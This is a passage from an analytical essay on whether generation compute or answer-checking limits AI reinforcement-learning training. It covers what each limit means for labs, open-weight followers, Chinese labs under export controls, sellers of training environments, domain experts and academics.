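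If generation is the limit, the largest labs' chips are their main advantage, because rivals must pay to run as many attempts. If checking is the limit, an extra chip is worth less and the labs have to compete for good graders, though they can still pay for exclusive access. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. There are roughly four or five large labs, so the higher price seems to compensate the seller for lost sales.

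Labs can also do the work themselves, and OpenAI is building an in-house data team. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A lab that hired the same experts at the same pay would save at most a third of Mercor's price and would have to manage them itself. For some labs, keeping their training plans secret may be worth more than the saving.

When both verifiability and generation cost limit training, the largest labs benefit from both their tasks and their chips, because better tasks make the chips more productive. The labs may also become less alike. In an interview for *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI's head of product for agents said that models were diverging as some labs concentrated on coding and others on business or consumer use. If few skills carry over between fields, a lab's choice of tasks determines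 what its model is good at.

### Smaller labs and the four-month gap

A founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs are more interested in fine-tuning on good examples than in reinforcement learning, because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build. Fine-tuning needs only one good attempt at a task, so it suits a lab short of computing power or reliable graders.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months. That is a shorter lag than we might expect if trailing labs lack chips and good graders. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute budget, both budgets double every year, and the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. The follower would need 9 to 12 months to reach the leader's current level. On the same assumptions, a follower with around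 40% of the leader's budget would lag by about four months. The rate at which cost falls comes from Epoch AI's figures for running models, so applying it to training is a guess, but the comparison suggests that followers get something from the leaders besides time to catch up.

The gap doesn't support a simple version of the checking view either. If the leaders' private verifiers were decisive, followers without them should be further behind. But the gap is estimated from benchmarks, which mostly cover easily checked work, and it may be wider on legal or financial work. The estimate also leaves out models that closed labs haven't released, such as the one that wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts.

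The evidence that followers avoid reinforcement learning is mixed. Kourabi and Patel thought in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team spent about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. But they put the share for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5%, so a small share was not unique to followers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* cites two more recent releases. Mistral Large 4, from a French developer much smaller than OpenAI, made its major gains through reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from fine-tuning. DeepSeek and Meituan have also published accounts of large reinforcement learning runs. Smaller labs can evidently do this kind of training, though nobody has shown they can match the largest runs.

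### Whether distillation lets followers escape

Distillation lets a follower benefit from both of the leader's advantages. The teacher can already solve the tasks because its developer paid for the failed attempts and for the verifiers used to distinguish them from successes. At the prices assumed earlier for long software tasks, a success costs $10 from a teacher that passes 50% of the time and $250 from a model that passes 2% of the time.

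Training on a teacher model's outputs relaxes the generation limit more than the checking limit. A follower without a verifier can't tell which of the teacher's attempts failed, so it copies some of the mistakes. An outsider also usually gets only the teacher's text, not the token probabilities that make on-policy distillation so informative. Copying alone gives the follower little chance of overtaking the teacher. The follower has to wait until the leader releases a model, then collect examples and train on them, which would produce a lag of some months. But published methods and shared environments could produce the same lag, so we can't infer from the four-month gap how much followers copy.

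The success of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is weak evidence about either limit until someone establishes how Moonshot trained it. K3 approached the performance of leading American systems in July 2026, although Moonshot had comparatively limited compute (Yu 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). The White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's model Fable (Semafor, *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*). Moonshot denied the accusations (Antena 3, *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*). Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some credited K3's technical innovations.

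### Chinese labs under export controls

American export controls cover advanced chips but not training data, so their effect depends on whether generation cost or verifiability is the main limit. Reinforcement learning is more exposed to the controls than pre-training because generation depends heavily on fast memory. ChinaTalk reports that a shortage of fast memory holds Chinese chips back more than a shortage of arithmetic capacity.

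If generation is the limit, Chinese labs therefore need foreign chips, which they can still rent abroad. Moonshot is in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs for serving its models, and has asked about capacity for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill to block such rentals, but the Senate has not. China itself blocks imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its domestic chip makers, although the US now allows their export to China.

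If checking is the limit, the controls don't cover the input that matters. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to industry sources in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, and this trade faces no serious legal obstacle. That averages $83 million per lab, under a tenth of what Anthropic discussed spending on environments alone. Among the sellers, AfterQuery gets at least $50 million of its recurring revenue from Chinese labs, about half the total by ChinaTalk's account, while Mercor gets only about 2% of its recurring revenue from them, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026).

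ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs save a lot of compute by buying environments that American labs have already tested, and cites a finding that generation takes over 70% of training time. That figure doesn't measure the saving, because a lab that buys a proven environment still has to generate its own attempts in it, and avoids only the attempts it would have wasted on bad ones. If a fifth of its tasks would have been unsound, it saves about a fifth of its attempts. Chinese labs also find bought data relatively poor and usually prefer to build their own, according to a visitor's notes (tomwong001, *The data industry is still immature*).

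A ban on data sales would also change who wins contracts. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of micro1 and Scale AI, two of Mercor's competitors, criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company helps those customers copy American models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office and win more clients there, including Chinese developers. micro1 says it doesn't sell to Chinese developers, so a ban would cost it nothing and take revenue from a rival.

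### Chip suppliers and sellers of environments

If generation is the limit, chip and cloud companies gain, especially those that offer more memory per dollar. Kourabi and Patel consider Amazon's Trainium chip attractive for reinforcement learning for this reason, and Anthropic is installing it in large volumes. If checking is the limit, demand for training chips grows more slowly, though companies still need them to run judge models and serve paying customers. Making tasks also takes compute. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

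Nvidia has a stake in both tasks and attempts. It took part in Mercor's November 2026 funding round, which valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). If tasks and attempts are complements, Nvidia also gains when Mercor's products lead labs to buy more chips.

Sellers of environments gain most if checking is the limit. Halluminate, which simulates financial work, has nine employees and annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures, according to its chief executive (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). If revenue is about $50 million, that is over $5 million per employee, though Halluminate also relies on a network of outside experts. The chief executive also said that four of the top five closed American labs were paying customers.

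Much of the profit comes from selling the same product repeatedly. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that micro1 earns gross margins of 80% to 90% on ready-made data it sells to several customers. But Halluminate's chief executive estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful, a three- to fourfold increase each year. If a seller's costs rise as fast, it has to raise prices or automate the work.

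Sellers also depend on a few buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models. Meta suspended its contracts after hackers broke into Mercor's systems in March. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the stolen data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, without exclusivity. Such a theft destroys the value of an exclusive contract even if the seller keeps its promises.

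If generation cost is the limit, labs can afford fewer attempts and need fewer tasks. But each unsound task then wastes more money, so sellers of well-tested tasks would lose less business than sellers of cheap ones.

### Experts, product companies and academics

Domain experts receive most of the money when a lab commissions new work. Mercor's contractors get 60% to 70% of what it bills, or more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. In the spring, Kannegieter had put the daily figure at over $1.5 million. If experts were scarce, we would expect their hourly pay to rise, but the increase shows only that Mercor is buying more expert work. Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble managing experts than finding them.

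Experts gain much less from resale. Suppose they receive 65% of the price of a data set, and the seller sells it to four more customers at the same price. Unless their contract gives them a share of later sales, they receive 13% of the total revenue. The seller's gross margin is 87%, within the range that micro1 reportedly earns. Experts may also be training a system to do their own work. Plato, a start-up backed by Microsoft's AI chief, pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

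Companies with popular products can get scores more cheaply because they already record whether a programmer kept a suggested change or a customer reopened a complaint, so they don't have to pay an expert to judge every attempt. Kourabi and Patel say that user data allowed the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf to train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Google could do the same with its documents and spreadsheets, though Kourabi and Patel think internal politics stands in the way. If generation is the limit, such data is worth less to a company without chips, and that company may do better to work with a lab. Amazon has instead blocked most AI agents from its site, so others can't easily learn from how people shop there.

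A market for ordinary companies' records is also forming. According to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026), micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year on such data. It offers more than $100,000 to any company that qualifies and more than $1 million for highly unusual data, so the budget would cover fewer than 10,000 companies. The records, which include procedures, project histories and customer data, show how a company works but not always whether a decision was good, so someone still has to turn many of them into verifiers.

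The limit determines what academics can study. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, one of Plesner's runs with a faulty verifier would cost about $130, while Khatri's study of scaling would cost over $800,000. A university group can therefore discover how verifiers fail, and its professors can write and check tasks. If generation is the limit, the group needs a company's help to find out whether its results hold for leading models. Exclusive contracts also prevent it from using many commercial environments, which makes open collections such as Prime Intellect's more valuable.

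### What the advocates sell

Many people who say an input is scarce also sell it. Their claims could still be right, but some have much better independent support than others.

| Claim | Who profits if buyers believe it | Evidence from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good tasks are scarce | Mechanize, Mercor, Scale AI and other sellers | Researchers at labs that buy tasks complain of poor quality; audits found faults in carefully made benchmarks |
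| Cheap tasks waste compute | Mechanize | Zhu and Kang found that corrected tasks gave better models; no independent study supports Mechanize's price |
| Environments must double in complexity every six to eight months | Halluminate | None public for the rate |
| Generation dominates the cost of training | Chip makers and developers of faster software | Morrison and colleagues metered it in a real project |
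| American data helps Chinese labs catch up | micro1, and American labs that compete with Chinese ones | Sales records and anonymous sources confirm purchases, but nobody has measured the effect on the models |

The labs that buy training environments aren't fully independent of the companies that sell them. Halluminate's chief executive says individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in his company. These researchers probably know better than most investors what their employers need, so their investment is some evidence of what labs need. The investment also gives them a personal reason to want labs to spend more on environments.
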